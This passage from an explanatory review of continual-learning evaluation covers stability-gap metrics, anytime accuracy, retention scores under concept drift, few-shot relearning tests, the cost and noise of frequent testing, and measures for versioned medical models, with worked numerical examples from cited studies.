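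They also defined measures that capture the low points in accuracy. Let *A(t,j)* be the accuracy on the held-out test set of task *j* after update *t*. The matrix entry *R(i,j)* is then *A(t,j)* at the last update of task *i*.

Minimum accuracy takes the lowest score on each earlier task since the learner finished that task, *m(j)*, and averages these:

min-ACC = [*m(1)* + … + *m(T−1)*] / (*T* − 1)

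Worst-case accuracy combines this with the present score on the current task *T*:

WC-ACC = *A(t,T)*/*T* + (1 − 1/*T*) × min-ACC

Windowed forgetting measures how steeply a score falls. For each task, the evaluator finds the largest drop between an earlier and a later test that both lie within *w* consecutive tests:

WF(*j*) = max [*A(s,j)* − *A(u,j)*], with test *s* before test *u* and both inside one window of *w* tests

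The evaluator then averages WF(*j*) over the tasks. De Lange and colleagues use windows of 10 and 100 tests.

In the three-task example from the accuracy matrix, ACC was 0.82 and BWT was −0.15. Suppose the score on task 1 had dropped from 0.95 to 0.35 just after task 2 began, then recovered to 0.80, and the score on task 2 had dropped from 0.90 to 0.55 just after task 3 began, then recovered to 0.85. ACC and BWT would stay the same. Minimum accuracy would be (0.35 + 0.55)/2 = 0.45 if neither score fell lower at any other time. Worst-case accuracy would be 0.92/3 + (2/3) × 0.45 ≈ 0.61. Windowed forgetting would be (0.60 + 0.35 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.32 if both drops fit within a window.

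On the 20-task photograph stream, ACC was 32.9%, worst-case accuracy was 4.1% and minimum accuracy was 0.5%. Nearly all of the 4.1% came from the task the network had just learned. Accuracy on a typical task fell by as much as 57 points within ten updates.

The evidence here for testing after every update is weaker than it seems, because much less frequent tests also gave low values. De Lange and colleagues repeated the evaluation at four frequencies on four image streams, and the table shows worst-case accuracy.

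| Stream | Updates per task | Test every update | Every 10 | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | about 500 | 77.7% | 81.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | about 400 | 17.9% | 18.3% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Split-MiniImagenet | about 200 | 4.1% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 300 | 13.7% | 15.1% | 18.3% | 18.9% |

On Split-MiniImagenet, testing every 1,000 updates already gave a worst-case accuracy of 7.1% and a minimum accuracy of 3.6%, so testing after every update accounts for only 3 of the 29 percentage points between ACC and worst-case accuracy. Part of the remaining difference arises because ACC measures only the final model, while the minimum covers the whole run. The timing of the sparse tests may also contribute, because with about 200 updates per task, every thousandth update falls close to a task boundary, where the drops occur.

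The digit stream is better evidence for frequent testing. Testing every 100 updates would give a worst case of 92.3%, while testing every update would give 77.7%.

De Lange and colleagues also varied how much the tasks differed by training the network on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, ACC fell by 6.6 points, but minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. A small difference in the end-of-task score can therefore hide a large difference in the depth of the gap.

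### Why old tasks dip and recover

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each update into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When a new task begins, the network already fits its stored examples well, so the first updates come almost entirely from the new examples, which produce large errors. Replay starts to correct the network only after these updates have increased its errors on the stored examples, so it preserves old tasks partly by making the network relearn them.

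The same reasoning applies to methods that store no examples. EWC's penalty on weight changes is zero until the weights move, and the earlier copy of the network that LwF tries to match is identical to the current network at the first update. De Lange and colleagues found gaps with both methods. GEM's corrected updates should have avoided the gap, but on the digit stream its gap was larger than that of plain replay. De Lange and colleagues only partly explained this result. Methods that give each task its own fixed part of the network do not forget, so they have no gap.

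A larger memory does not remove the gap, which shrank but persisted on the digit stream when replay could draw on every example seen so far. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gap also persists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn. Their agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks that had the same physics but scrambled the agent's four measurements differently. Although the agents kept training on all tasks met so far, in equal proportions, all four learning algorithms lost much of their performance on an old task after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully.

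Pusch and colleagues also tested whether the dip was unavoidable. They took the networks saved after successive tasks and evaluated networks whose weights lay on the straight line between them. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed close to its level at both ends of the line, although it had dipped during training. For these two, at least on average, there was a path to the new weights without a deep dip, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line, so the experiment does not show that such a path always exists.

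This result is a reason to look at the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reviews evidence that momentum, which carries part of each weight change into the next, makes the network overshoot when the task changes. The paper's own optimizer briefly makes the network's units more responsive when the network is uncertain, which allows fast learning that fades again. It reduced the gap on several image benchmarks, though the tests mainly kept all past data available. Language models show a similar dip when developers continue pretraining them on new text, and according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), that dip still lacks a theoretical explanation.

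How much the gap matters depends on which copy of the model people use. If a fraud detector answers queries with the same weights it is training, its customers are affected when performance drops. If the operator instead trains a separate copy and releases it after performance recovers, customers avoid the drop, and testing each release measures the performance they get. The operator can still use the curve to decide when to stop training.

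### Average anytime accuracy

Minimum accuracy depends on a single moment for each task. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, report a score that uses the whole curve. Anytime accuracy at test *t*, AA(*t*), is the mean accuracy on the held-out tests of all tasks met so far. Average anytime accuracy is its mean over all *n* tests in the run:

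AAA = [AA(1) + AA(2) + … + AA(*n*)] / *n*

One study tested learners every ten updates to expose those that perform well only at the end of the stream. GDumb, for example, stores examples and trains on them only after the stream ends. On a five-task version of CIFAR-10 with the largest memory, its final accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 55.7% for the best of the other memory-based learners. Its average anytime accuracy was 0 because it had no usable model before the end.

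Average anytime accuracy (AAA) is not very sensitive to short dips. Suppose a learner scores 80% in 190 of 200 tests and 20% in the ten tests after a new task begins. Its AAA is 77%, the same as that of a learner that always scores 77%, even though its minimum accuracy is 20%.

AAA also gives weight to the early part of the stream, which is easier when each task adds new classes. This probably explains much of the gap between plain replay's AAA of 60.3% and its final accuracy of 49.4% in the same experiment. The two numbers are not directly comparable, and AAA scores can be compared fairly only between learners on the same stream with the same test schedule.

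### Scores on a concept that no longer holds

All of these measures count a drop in accuracy on an old task as a loss, but after real drift the operator may want that drop. Cossu and colleagues still recommend tracking accuracy on a concept that is no longer relevant. They argue that changes in this accuracy can reveal how new learning affects what the model already knew, and that a model should ideally keep high-level knowledge shared by several concepts.

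One of their own experiments can test this argument. A network sees all ten MNIST digits throughout, but the yes-or-no question changes four times. The five questions are whether the digit is even, greater than 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting one as prime), or from 2 to 5. A learner that has mastered the prime question perfectly would score 20% on the even-number question, because the two rules agree only on 2 and 9. It would score 70% on the 2-to-5 question, because those rules agree on seven digits. Both scores come from the overlap between the rules, so neither measures memory.

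The effect on BWT is large. Cossu and colleagues measure BWT in Cohen's kappa, where a perfect score is 1. If all digits are equally common and the questions use the same code for yes and no, a learner that immediately masters each new question has an average kappa of about −0.17 on the old ones, and therefore a BWT of about −1.17. The four learners in the experiment had values between −0.85 and −1.06, so by this measure all four forgot less than a learner that adapted perfectly. A better BWT on this stream can mean that the learner was slower to give up the old rule.

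When the old and new tasks use the same inputs and the same two possible answers, the old score can be calculated from the errors on each digit under the new rule. On any digit where the two rules disagree, an error under the new rule is a correct answer under the old one.

The recommendation is more useful when drift changes only some labels, or when some old inputs stop arriving. Suppose a reader has bought a home and no longer wants articles about dwellings, but still wants football news, which the site doesn't publish during the summer. An evaluator can split the old test set into articles whose labels have changed and articles whose labels still hold. Falling accuracy on the football articles is forgetting, which the summer's prequential score would not show.

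Neither half of the split test measures knowledge that the concepts share, such as the ability to tell a 3 from an 8. A network can fully keep that ability while applying a different rule. One way to check for it is to retrain the network on the old rule and measure how quickly it learns.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

When a learner with replay recovers from a stability gap, it may have relearned the old task from its stored examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* by training a small language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new biographies only, with no replay. The answers in the new biographies overlapped with those in only one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed early, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly without recovering again. Since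 the model never saw the old facts again, the partial recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to overlap in how the model represents different people. Because of this overlap, learning new answers shifts every representation in a common direction, towards the new answers. The model then favours these over the old answers, although the differences between the old facts remain nearly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the common shift interferes with them, and further training reverses it. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared.

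The outcome depended on the data. When the answers in the new biographies overlapped with those in both old sets, recall of both sets declined steadily instead of collapsing and then recovering. A low score on a single test could therefore reflect either hidden knowledge or lasting damage, and the shape of the later curve shows which.

In few-shot evaluation, the evaluator copies the model, trains the copy briefly on a few examples of an old task, and then tests it. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* for six learning methods on five image streams with up to 20 tasks. For every saved model and every task, they allowed 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples and ten updates. They describe these counts both as examples per task and as examples per class, so "five examples" may mean 25 for a task with five classes.

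With no examples, naive fine-tuning often scored close to random guessing on old tasks, far below replay. With five examples, it regained much of the lost accuracy and came close to the replay methods. The examples helped much more on tasks the network had already learned than on tasks it had not yet seen. The comparison with unseen tasks is needed because a capable network can learn an easy task quickly without any memory of it.

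The same procedure applied to future tasks measures plasticity. Accuracy immediately after training on a task was nearly the same for all methods, so it could not rank them. After ten examples of tasks they had not yet learned, the methods differed clearly, and EWC got worse at learning new tasks over the longer streams. Forward transfer (FWT) would not have shown this.

Few-shot results leave open what exactly the network retained. It may remember the answers, or it may only be familiar with the type of image, the format or the set of possible answers. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these explanations with invented facts, such as the element associated with a fictional name. A language model with about 1.5 billion weights met each fact in one of three ways:

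- **Learned:** the model trained on the correct fact.
- **Control:** the model trained on the same name and the same answer, but never in combination.
- **Wrong:** the model trained on the name with a different, plausible answer.

Each fact went through all three histories in separate runs, so differences in difficulty between facts cancel out. The model then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other new facts, without replay. After the model had forgotten much of the original material, Zhou retaught each fact and measured how fast the odds of the correct answer rose. Zhou subtracted each run's starting level so that a fact did not score well merely because the model still partly remembered it.

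Facts in the learned condition improved faster than the controls in all three repetitions of the main two-way comparison. Their average advantage over the first 16 updates was 0.177 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of the correct answer rose by a factor about 1.19 times as large as for the controls. The facts with a wrong answer had no advantage over the controls (−0.002). This is evidence against practice with the question alone explaining the effect, but does not rule it out, because the wrong answer may also have interfered with learning the right one.

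Earlier learning gave a small practical saving of roughly 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the approximately four updates that facts new to the model needed to reach a 90% probability of the correct answer. The estimate comes from one model and synthetic facts, and the new facts used as the reference were a separate set. The learned facts were only partly forgotten and were still ahead of the controls before reteaching, although the saving remained after statistical adjustment for this head start. The saving stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, while the visible gap between learned and control facts shrank and then grew again, so accuracy over that range was a poor guide to how much the earlier learning still helped.

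An operator can use such tests to choose between a short refresher and full retraining. For example, a traffic forecaster may do badly on December data when tested in June. If a copy recovers after training on a few days of December traffic, the forecaster needs less work before winter than if the copy does not recover. However, the few-shot score does not measure how well the deployed model works now. A model that fails on old fraud schemes lets those frauds through, even if five examples would restore its accuracy.

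### The cost and noise of frequent tests

Testing after every update takes a great deal of computation. On the 20-task photograph stream, the network trains for about 200 updates per task. Testing it after each update on every task seen so far takes about 42,000 single-task tests, compared with 210 when testing only at the end of each task. With 500 held-out images per task, that is about 21 million predictions, while training, including replay, processes only about a million images. Few-shot evaluation adds training to every test. Inamdar and colleagues needed 2,000 test passes for one method on a 20-task stream, even though they tested only at the ends of tasks.

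To limit computation, an evaluator can test most often where dips are likely. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. This requires knowing when a task begins. On a natural stream, an evaluator could start dense testing when a drift detector raises an alarm, but would miss the steepest part of the drop if the alarm came late. Sparse testing can also give the wrong time for the deepest forgetting. Using widely spaced checkpoints, Zhou placed it at step 250, but denser checkpoints showed that it occurred between steps 75 and 125, where the remaining advantage of the learned facts was only about a third as large.

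De Lange and colleagues suggest testing a saved copy of the model on a separate machine while the learner continues. How often the tests can run then depends on how long one round takes. Monitoring takes less computation if it uses a single fixed reference set for all tasks. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* compares each updated model's next-token predictions on such a set with those of the original model. The computation does not grow with the number of tasks, but the measure reflects any change in behaviour, including useful learning, so it can only indicate that a proper test is due.

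Having to store test data is the other drawback, since the learner cannot train on held-out examples. De Lange and colleagues tested whether training examples could replace them. On the photograph stream, minimum accuracy was 0.5% with either kind, but the largest drop within 100 tests was 80 points with training examples and 65 with held-out ones. Training examples could therefore serve as an early warning, though they would overstate the drop.

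Frequent testing also introduces a bias, because the minimum of many noisy measurements lies below the true minimum. Suppose a model's accuracy is always exactly 80% and each test uses 100 newly drawn images. Single results will vary by about 4 points either way, and the lowest of 200 tests will typically be about 69%. With 1,000 images per test, it will be about 76%. The bias is larger for older tasks because they are tested more times. The first of 20 tasks is tested about 3,800 times after training on it ends, and with 100 images per test its lowest result would typically be about 66%, even though the model forgot nothing.

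Reusing the same test images reduces this bias because the sampling error stays mostly the same between tests. In De Lange and colleagues' results on the digit stream, minimum accuracy was 72.3% with the full test sets, 73.0% with 1,000 images per task and 69.4% with 100. The largest drop within 100 tests grew from 20.8 points with the full sets to 27.8 with 100 images. The minimum accuracies varied by several points between repeated runs, so their differences alone are weak evidence, but small samples gave larger drops on all three streams tested.

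Averaging repeated runs at each step before looking for a low point avoids most of this bias. Pusch and colleagues averaged 15 episodes per test and then 50 independent runs, and still found the dips. Averaging can make a dip look shallower if it comes at slightly different moments in different runs, so it is more likely to understate a dip than exaggerate it. An operator with one deployed model has no repeated runs to average, but can disregard a low value if the tests just before and after it are not also low. This risks dismissing a real dip that lasted only a few updates.

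*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that language models' scores fluctuate between checkpoints, and that averaging the weights of several checkpoints or pooling their predictions makes the scores steadier. Unlike smoothing the measurements, this changes the model being evaluated, so the result is relevant only if the operator deploys the combined model.

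Any threshold for calling a change "forgetting" also has to exceed the variation from training itself. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the measured distance between their answers was below 0.03. But two models with the same learning history that differed only in the random seed were 0.040 apart, so even they would have counted as different.

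## Running both protocols on the same stream

An evaluator can run both protocols on one stream by keeping a running score and saving a copy of the model at every drift for later held-out tests. Cossu and colleagues did this on two streams of MNIST digits, one with only virtual drift and one with only real drift. Under virtual drift, the two scores complement each other. Under real drift, backward transfer (BWT) ranks the learners in reverse order of how well they learned each new concept.

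### Two streams of digits

Each stream has five concepts, and the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about each image. In the virtual-drift stream, the question is always whether the digit is odd or even, and each concept has a new pair of digits, one odd and one even. In the real-drift stream, the question covers all ten digits and changes four times.

Cossu and colleagues compared naive fine-tuning, experience replay, adaptive random forest and AGEM, a relative of GEM that corrects any update that would raise the average loss on a small memory of past examples. The three neural learners use the same network, with one hidden layer of 512 units, and train once on each batch of ten images. Replay adds ten images from a memory of 500 to every batch. Instead of pixels, the learners receive 30 numbers per image, computed with a compression method called UMAP that the researchers had fitted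 in advance on all of MNIST. The features therefore reflect all ten digits before the stream begins, which probably makes learning and remembering easier than for a network that starts from raw images.

The running score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, over the last 1,000 predictions, and it restarts at each drift. For retention, Cossu and colleagues average kappa over all entries on and below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, and they average BWT over every stage instead of only the last. The table's "just learned" figure is mean kappa minus two thirds of BWT, which equals the average kappa on each concept just after the learner finished it, with more weight on earlier concepts. All figures are averages over ten runs with different orders of concepts.

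| Learner | Mean kappa, virtual | BWT, virtual | Just learned, virtual | Mean kappa, real | BWT, real | Just learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.97 | 0.27 | −0.85 | 0.84 |
| AGEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.98 | 0.24 | −0.99 | 0.90 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.97 | 0.24 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.95 | 0.24 | −1.06 | 0.95 |

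Under virtual drift, replay retained nearly everything it had learned. Naive fine-tuning learned each pair just as well, but its kappa on earlier pairs was only about 0.2, not far above guessing. On the running score, however, fine-tuning did best, AGEM came close, and replay was slightly lower. The random forest recovered faster than fine-tuning on the first examples after a drift, because it learns from single examples while the networks wait for a batch of ten. After that, it generally scored lower.

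Cossu and colleagues conclude that protection against forgetting slows adaptation. In the "just learned" column, all four learners finished the concepts at 0.95 to 0.98, so replay probably fell behind mostly early in each concept, before it had mastered the new pair of digits. Some loss is expected, since half of the images in each replay update show old digits, which the running score never tests again. The experiment is modest evidence for a general rule, because the gap was small and all three neural learners used the same learning rate, which may suit some of them better than others.

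### Why the retention scores fail when the rules conflict

Under real drift, the random forest had the best running score, fine-tuning and AGEM were level, and replay struggled to learn each new question. The "just learned" column gives the same order, and BWT reverses it. Mean kappa is nearly the same for all the learners. These results arise because the five questions contradict one another on most digits. The table lists the digits for which the answer to each question is yes, counting 0 as a multiple of three and 1 as a prime, and how many of the ten digits have the same answer for each pair of questions.

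| Question | Digits with answer yes | Same as "above 4" | Same as "multiple of three" | Same as "prime" | Same as "from 2 to 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | – | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Multiple of three | 0, 3, 6, 9 | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| Prime | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | – | – | – | 7 |
| From 2 to 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – | – | – |

"Even" and "above 4" have the same answer only for the digits 1, 3, 6 and 8. If the digits are equally common, a model that answers one question perfectly scores 40% when the same answers are graded on the other. For each of the other six digits, any answer is right for one question and wrong for the other, so a model that gives one fixed answer per digit cannot average more than (4 + 3)/10, or 70%, over the two questions.

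Because of these disagreements, a learner that masters every new question immediately and completely forgets the old ones has a BWT of about −1.17 on this stream. Its kappa on an old question is (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2 for the pair "even" and "above 4", and averages −0.165 over all ten pairs of questions. Its mean kappa is also low. Whatever the order of the concepts, the matrix has five 1s on the diagonal and ten entries below it that sum to −1.65, so the mean is (5 − 1.65)/15, or about 0.22.

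All four real learners scored higher than this perfect adapter on both mean kappa and BWT. Replay scored highest, although it learned the new questions least well.

A model that never learns during the stream can do even better on mean kappa and BWT. Suppose it always gives the answer that is correct for most of the five questions for each digit, so yes for 2, 3, 5 and 6 and no for the rest. It is right 62% of the time on average, the most any fixed set of answers can achieve over the five questions. Its mean kappa, averaged over all orders of the concepts, is about 0.23, and its BWT is 0 because its answers never change. Both scores are better than the perfect adapter's, although its running kappa would also be only 0.23, against 1 for the perfect adapter.

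The comparison is meaningful only when the model is told which question applies or can work it out. A model that stored a separate set of answers for each question, and received a label identifying the question, could reach a mean kappa of 1 and a BWT of 0. Without that information, even a model with perfect memory could not choose the right set, because the images are the same under every question, and the retention test would penalise it for failing to guess which question was being tested.

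Replay has trouble with these streams because its stored images carry old labels. Early in the second concept, nearly everything in its memory dates from the first. If the question has changed from "even" to "above 4", each update combines ten images with new labels and ten with old ones. The two sets of labels conflict for six of the ten digits, so the updates push the network about equally toward the old and new answers. AGEM's results are harder to explain. Its correction blocks updates that would hurt performance on the old question, which should also make a contradictory question harder to learn. Yet AGEM learned the new questions as well as naive fine-tuning did, and forgot the old ones as completely.

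One remedy is to clear outdated examples out of the memory, as Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. When their detector finds that a class has changed, the method replaces that class's stored examples with a few newly labelled ones. It matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch on new data with far fewer labels and far less computation. Their streams contain classes that return with a different appearance, such as kittens that have grown into cats. A photograph of a kitten still shows a cat, so this is closer to virtual drift than to a change of question. On the five digit questions, clearing the memory would remove the conflicting labels but also the only record of the earlier rules. Replay would then behave much like naive fine-tuning, with a better running score and a worse BWT.

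### A retention test that lets the model find the concept

*Don't Look Back in Anger* applies both protocols to learners that store each concept separately. It proposes MAGIC Net, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. When a drift detector raises an alarm, MAGIC Net freezes its weights and trains a mask, a set of multipliers between 0 and 1, to reuse them for the new concept. For 30 batches it trains three candidates at once, two that use only a mask and one that also adds new weights, and keeps the one with the best running score. It also stores the masks for earlier concepts. The comparison includes the same recurrent network without any protection against forgetting, and cPNN, which freezes the old network and adds another beside it at every alarm. It also includes adaptive random forest, with and without the most recent labels among its inputs.

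The experiments use one artificial source and three real ones: weather, air quality and household electricity use. The real sources contain actual measurements, but the researchers constructed the labels using rules. A weather label might indicate whether the temperature is higher than an hour earlier, or whether it is above the median of the last ten hours. Every rule also has a reversed version, so a model that is perfect on one rule gets every answer wrong on its reverse. For each source, the researchers built 50 streams of five or eight concepts by combining rules at random. They computed the running kappa from each drift onwards and held out the last 2,000 examples of each concept for the retention test. The table gives the results for weather when the learners knew exactly when each drift occurred.

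| Learner | Running kappa, first 6,400 examples | Running kappa, whole concept | Mean kappa, retention test | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random forest with recent labels | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Recurrent network, no protection | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| cPNN | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| MAGIC Net | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.24 |

The unprotected network has a better running score than cPNN, but cPNN does much better on the retention test. MAGIC Net leads on the running score and on mean kappa. BWT is misleading again, because the plain random forest has the best value only because it hardly learned the concepts and so had little to forget.

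In the retention test, the saved copies of the random forests and of the unprotected network made predictions without using the test labels, while MAGIC Net and cPNN used those labels to choose among their stored masks or networks. At each step they predicted with whichever stored version had the best record so far on that test set, and after 500 of the 2,000 examples they kept the best one for the rest. Using the labels solves the problem that made the digit experiment uninterpretable, because the labels can now be used to identify which rule applies. It also resembles deployment when an old concept returns and labels start to arrive.

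However, the gap between 0.49 for MAGIC Net and 0.11 for the unprotected network now has two causes, stored knowledge and the chance to select it. The running scores do not have this problem. A fairer baseline for this comparison would save a copy of the unprotected network at each alarm and choose among the copies in the same way. It might do very well, since it would keep every concept intact, and it would need little storage here because the network for the weather data has only 25 hidden units.

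The shortcuts that inflate running scores can also inflate held-out scores. In the artificial source, consecutive labels match 87% of the time. The random forest with recent labels among its inputs learned mainly to repeat them, and its running kappa was 0.73 from the start to the end of each concept. Its mean kappa in the retention test was also 0.73, the highest of any model, compared with 0.64 for MAGIC Net, and its BWT was 0. Copying works as well in the retention test as on the live stream because the test examples arrive in their original order, each with the previous labels available. High scores on both protocols therefore don't prove that a model has learned any of the concepts.

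Errors in drift detection also affected the two protocols' results differently. The researchers simulated drift alarms at chosen error rates instead of using real detectors. When 30% of the drifts went unnoticed, MAGIC Net's running kappa over whole weather concepts fell only from 0.67 to 0.66, but its mean kappa in the retention test fell from 0.49 to 0.42. After a missed drift, the current mask keeps training, so it adapts to the new concept but overwrites what it held for the old one. When 30% of alarms were false, mean kappa in the retention test rose to 0.53, perhaps because each extra alarm stored another version to choose from.

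### Whether retention slows adaptation

Cossu and colleagues found that protecting a learner against forgetting lowers its performance on the current concept. Hammoud and colleagues, who proposed near-future accuracy after experiments on photo streams, concluded that retention and adaptation are "closely linked". Both findings can be right because the experiments differ in their data, scores and the computation they allow.

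The data probably matter most. In Hammoud and colleagues' streams, people keep uploading photographs of the same landmarks and regions, and the labels stay the same, so training on old photographs helps a model classify new ones. In Cossu and colleagues' virtual-drift stream, the old digits never return, so remembering them cannot improve the running score. In their real-drift stream, the old labels are often wrong.

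Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) give this explanation a formal basis in *To Retain or to Adapt?*. They compare two learners that make the same number of updates of the same size. The joint learner trains on a mixture of all data so far, like replay with an unlimited memory. The independent learner resets its weights at every new task and trains only on the current one. The score is the average performance on the current task throughout training, which is similar to prequential evaluation. On CLEAR, a set of dated photographs whose classes change slowly over a decade, the joint learner averaged 0.681 and the independent one 0.465. On a sequence of five unrelated datasets, the joint learner was slightly worse, at 0.430 against 0.470. On ten robot-arm tasks it was much worse, with a success rate of 0.274 against 0.514.

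They divide the difference between the learners into two parts. A learner that starts from scratch makes extra errors while it warms up, once per task. The joint learner, when trained on conflicting old data, has a higher error rate even after it has settled, for as long as the task lasts. Dividing the warm-up errors that memory avoids by the lasting difference in error rates gives the critical task duration, the point at which memory stops being an advantage. For example, if memory avoids 60 errors after each drift but makes the settled model wrong 2 percentage points more often, the advantage is used up after 60/0.02 = 3,000 examples. If old and new data do not conflict, the lasting difference is zero and memory never becomes a handicap. CLEAR is close to this case. The joint learner's lead shrank from 0.216 with 3,000 training steps per task to 0.10 with 12,000, but it stayed positive.

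The same researchers tested the role of conflict directly with CIFAR-10 images. In one set of streams they scrambled pixels in a central patch of the image without changing the labels, and in another they randomly reassigned the labels of some training images. The label changes did more lasting harm. Within each set, stronger changes lowered the joint learner's advantage by an amount that did not depend on task length, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence about the role of the data than a comparison between Cossu and Hammoud, because the learners and the score stayed the same.

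These figures do not directly measure the value of replay over naive fine-tuning, though, because the independent learner discards its weights at every task, while fine-tuning keeps them. Part of the joint learner's lead on CLEAR may therefore come from carrying weights forward, which does not require storing past examples.

A learner can also keep only some of its past data. Lanzillota and colleagues simulated a concept that drifts at random and calculated how many recent tasks a learner should train on. The best number was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at a hundred and 1 at a thousand. The more examples a learner gets before the concept changes, the less it needs related data from earlier tasks.

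The choice of score can also make the two protocols disagree. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, the conflict between adaptation and retention disappeared when near-future accuracy replaced online accuracy. Even then, the two abilities did not match exactly. On the landmark photographs, training on batches of half recent and half random past examples gave almost the same near-future accuracy as training on random past examples alone, but lower retention. Repeated labels probably do not explain the conflict in the digit experiment, since MNIST has no albums, so testing on later examples probably would not reverse its result.

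Researchers usually judge how well past learning helps with a new task by the score after training on it. A method such as EWC restricts that training to protect old tasks, so the score combines the value of the retained knowledge with the effect of the restriction. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* They froze the network's features after each task, trained a temporary classifier on a few examples of the next task, and tested it. By this measure, methods that forgot less tended to do better on new tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.92 with five examples per class. With the same images grouped into five broader tasks, it was only 0.30, which was not statistically significant.

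The correlation may be confounded. The two methods that usually forgot least, joint training on all tasks and a meta-learning method, also had access to all past data, which could have improved both scores. The result also doesn't contradict Cossu and colleagues. Their running score includes the performance lost by protecting old knowledge because that loss affects the deployed model, and an operator choosing between complete learners wants it counted. Chen and colleagues' measure is more useful to someone who will build something else with the trained features.

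Computation also affects the trade-off between learning efficacy and retention. Lanzillota and colleagues credit *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* with an early observation that the two conflict. On CLOC, Ghunaim and colleagues found that the slow replay methods MIR and GSS retained slightly more, despite their much lower online accuracy. That low accuracy came partly from the batches they missed while selecting examples, so it is weaker evidence about retention. Hammoud and colleagues let their learners store the whole stream. In their slower setting, the method with the best near-future accuracy on the landmark photographs also retained 77% of what it was tested on.

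Retained knowledge can also speed up learning without showing up in an ordinary retention test. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) retrained a model on a past task after a series of distractor tasks and found that it had kept knowledge that a test without retraining misses. On a stream with recurring concepts, such knowledge would improve the running score each time a concept returned. Neither digit stream repeats a concept, so the experiment on those streams could not detect this benefit.

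The networks in *Don't Look Back in Anger* illustrate both sides of the dispute on the same data. On all three real sources, cPNN led the unprotected network over the first 6,400 examples after a drift, so its frozen knowledge gave it a head start. Over whole concepts, it fell behind on weather and air quality and was about level on electricity use. The critical task duration predicts this kind of temporary lead, although the cause may differ here because cPNN does not replay old data. MAGIC Net stayed ahead of the unprotected network on all three sources, which suggests that a learner can keep old knowledge without slowing down if it stores that knowledge apart from the weights it is training. However, MAGIC Net had the advantage of training three candidates after each alarm while the unprotected network trained one, and the running scores do not account for the extra computation.

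## Assessing adaptive medical devices and language-model agents

Makers of adaptive medical devices usually retrain their models in steps and release numbered versions. Assistants built on language models often keep their weights fixed and learn by editing their own notes and instructions. These systems rarely learn the way the networks in the digit experiments did. In 2026 several groups published ways to measure adaptation and retention in them.

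### Versions of a medical model

AI medical devices have traditionally used locked models, which always give the same output for the same input. Locking prevents behaviour that nobody has evaluated, but performance can decline as patients, scanners and clinical practice change. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) study models that developers retrain in distinct steps. They reserve the term "adaptive" for these models, excluding those that update on every example. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but their article states that it does not represent the agency's views or policy.

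A developer might start a new version because performance has dropped, hospitals have changed their equipment, or a lot of new data has accumulated. The developer usually updates the test data too, since a model tuned against one test set for several versions may overfit it, and the old patients may no longer be typical. But if the model and the test set change together, a higher score can come from a better model or an easier test.

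Burgon and colleagues separate the two causes with one extra test, which runs the old version on the new test set. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, let *R(i,j)* be the score of version *i* on the test set collected for version *j*. For version *V*, they define

Learning = *R(V,V)* − *R(V−1,V)*

Potential = *R(V−1,V−1)* − *R(V−1,V)*

Learning compares two versions on the same test set, so only the model differs. Potential compares the old version's scores on two test sets, so only the data differ. It is positive when the new test set is harder for the old version. When potential is subtracted from learning, the term *R(V−1,V)* cancels:

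Learning − Potential = *R(V,V)* − *R(V−1,V−1)*

The right-hand side is the change that a developer would report after testing each version only on its own test set.

Burgon and colleagues illustrate this with two scenarios in which a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, shown in the first two rows of the table. The third row adds a less favorable case.

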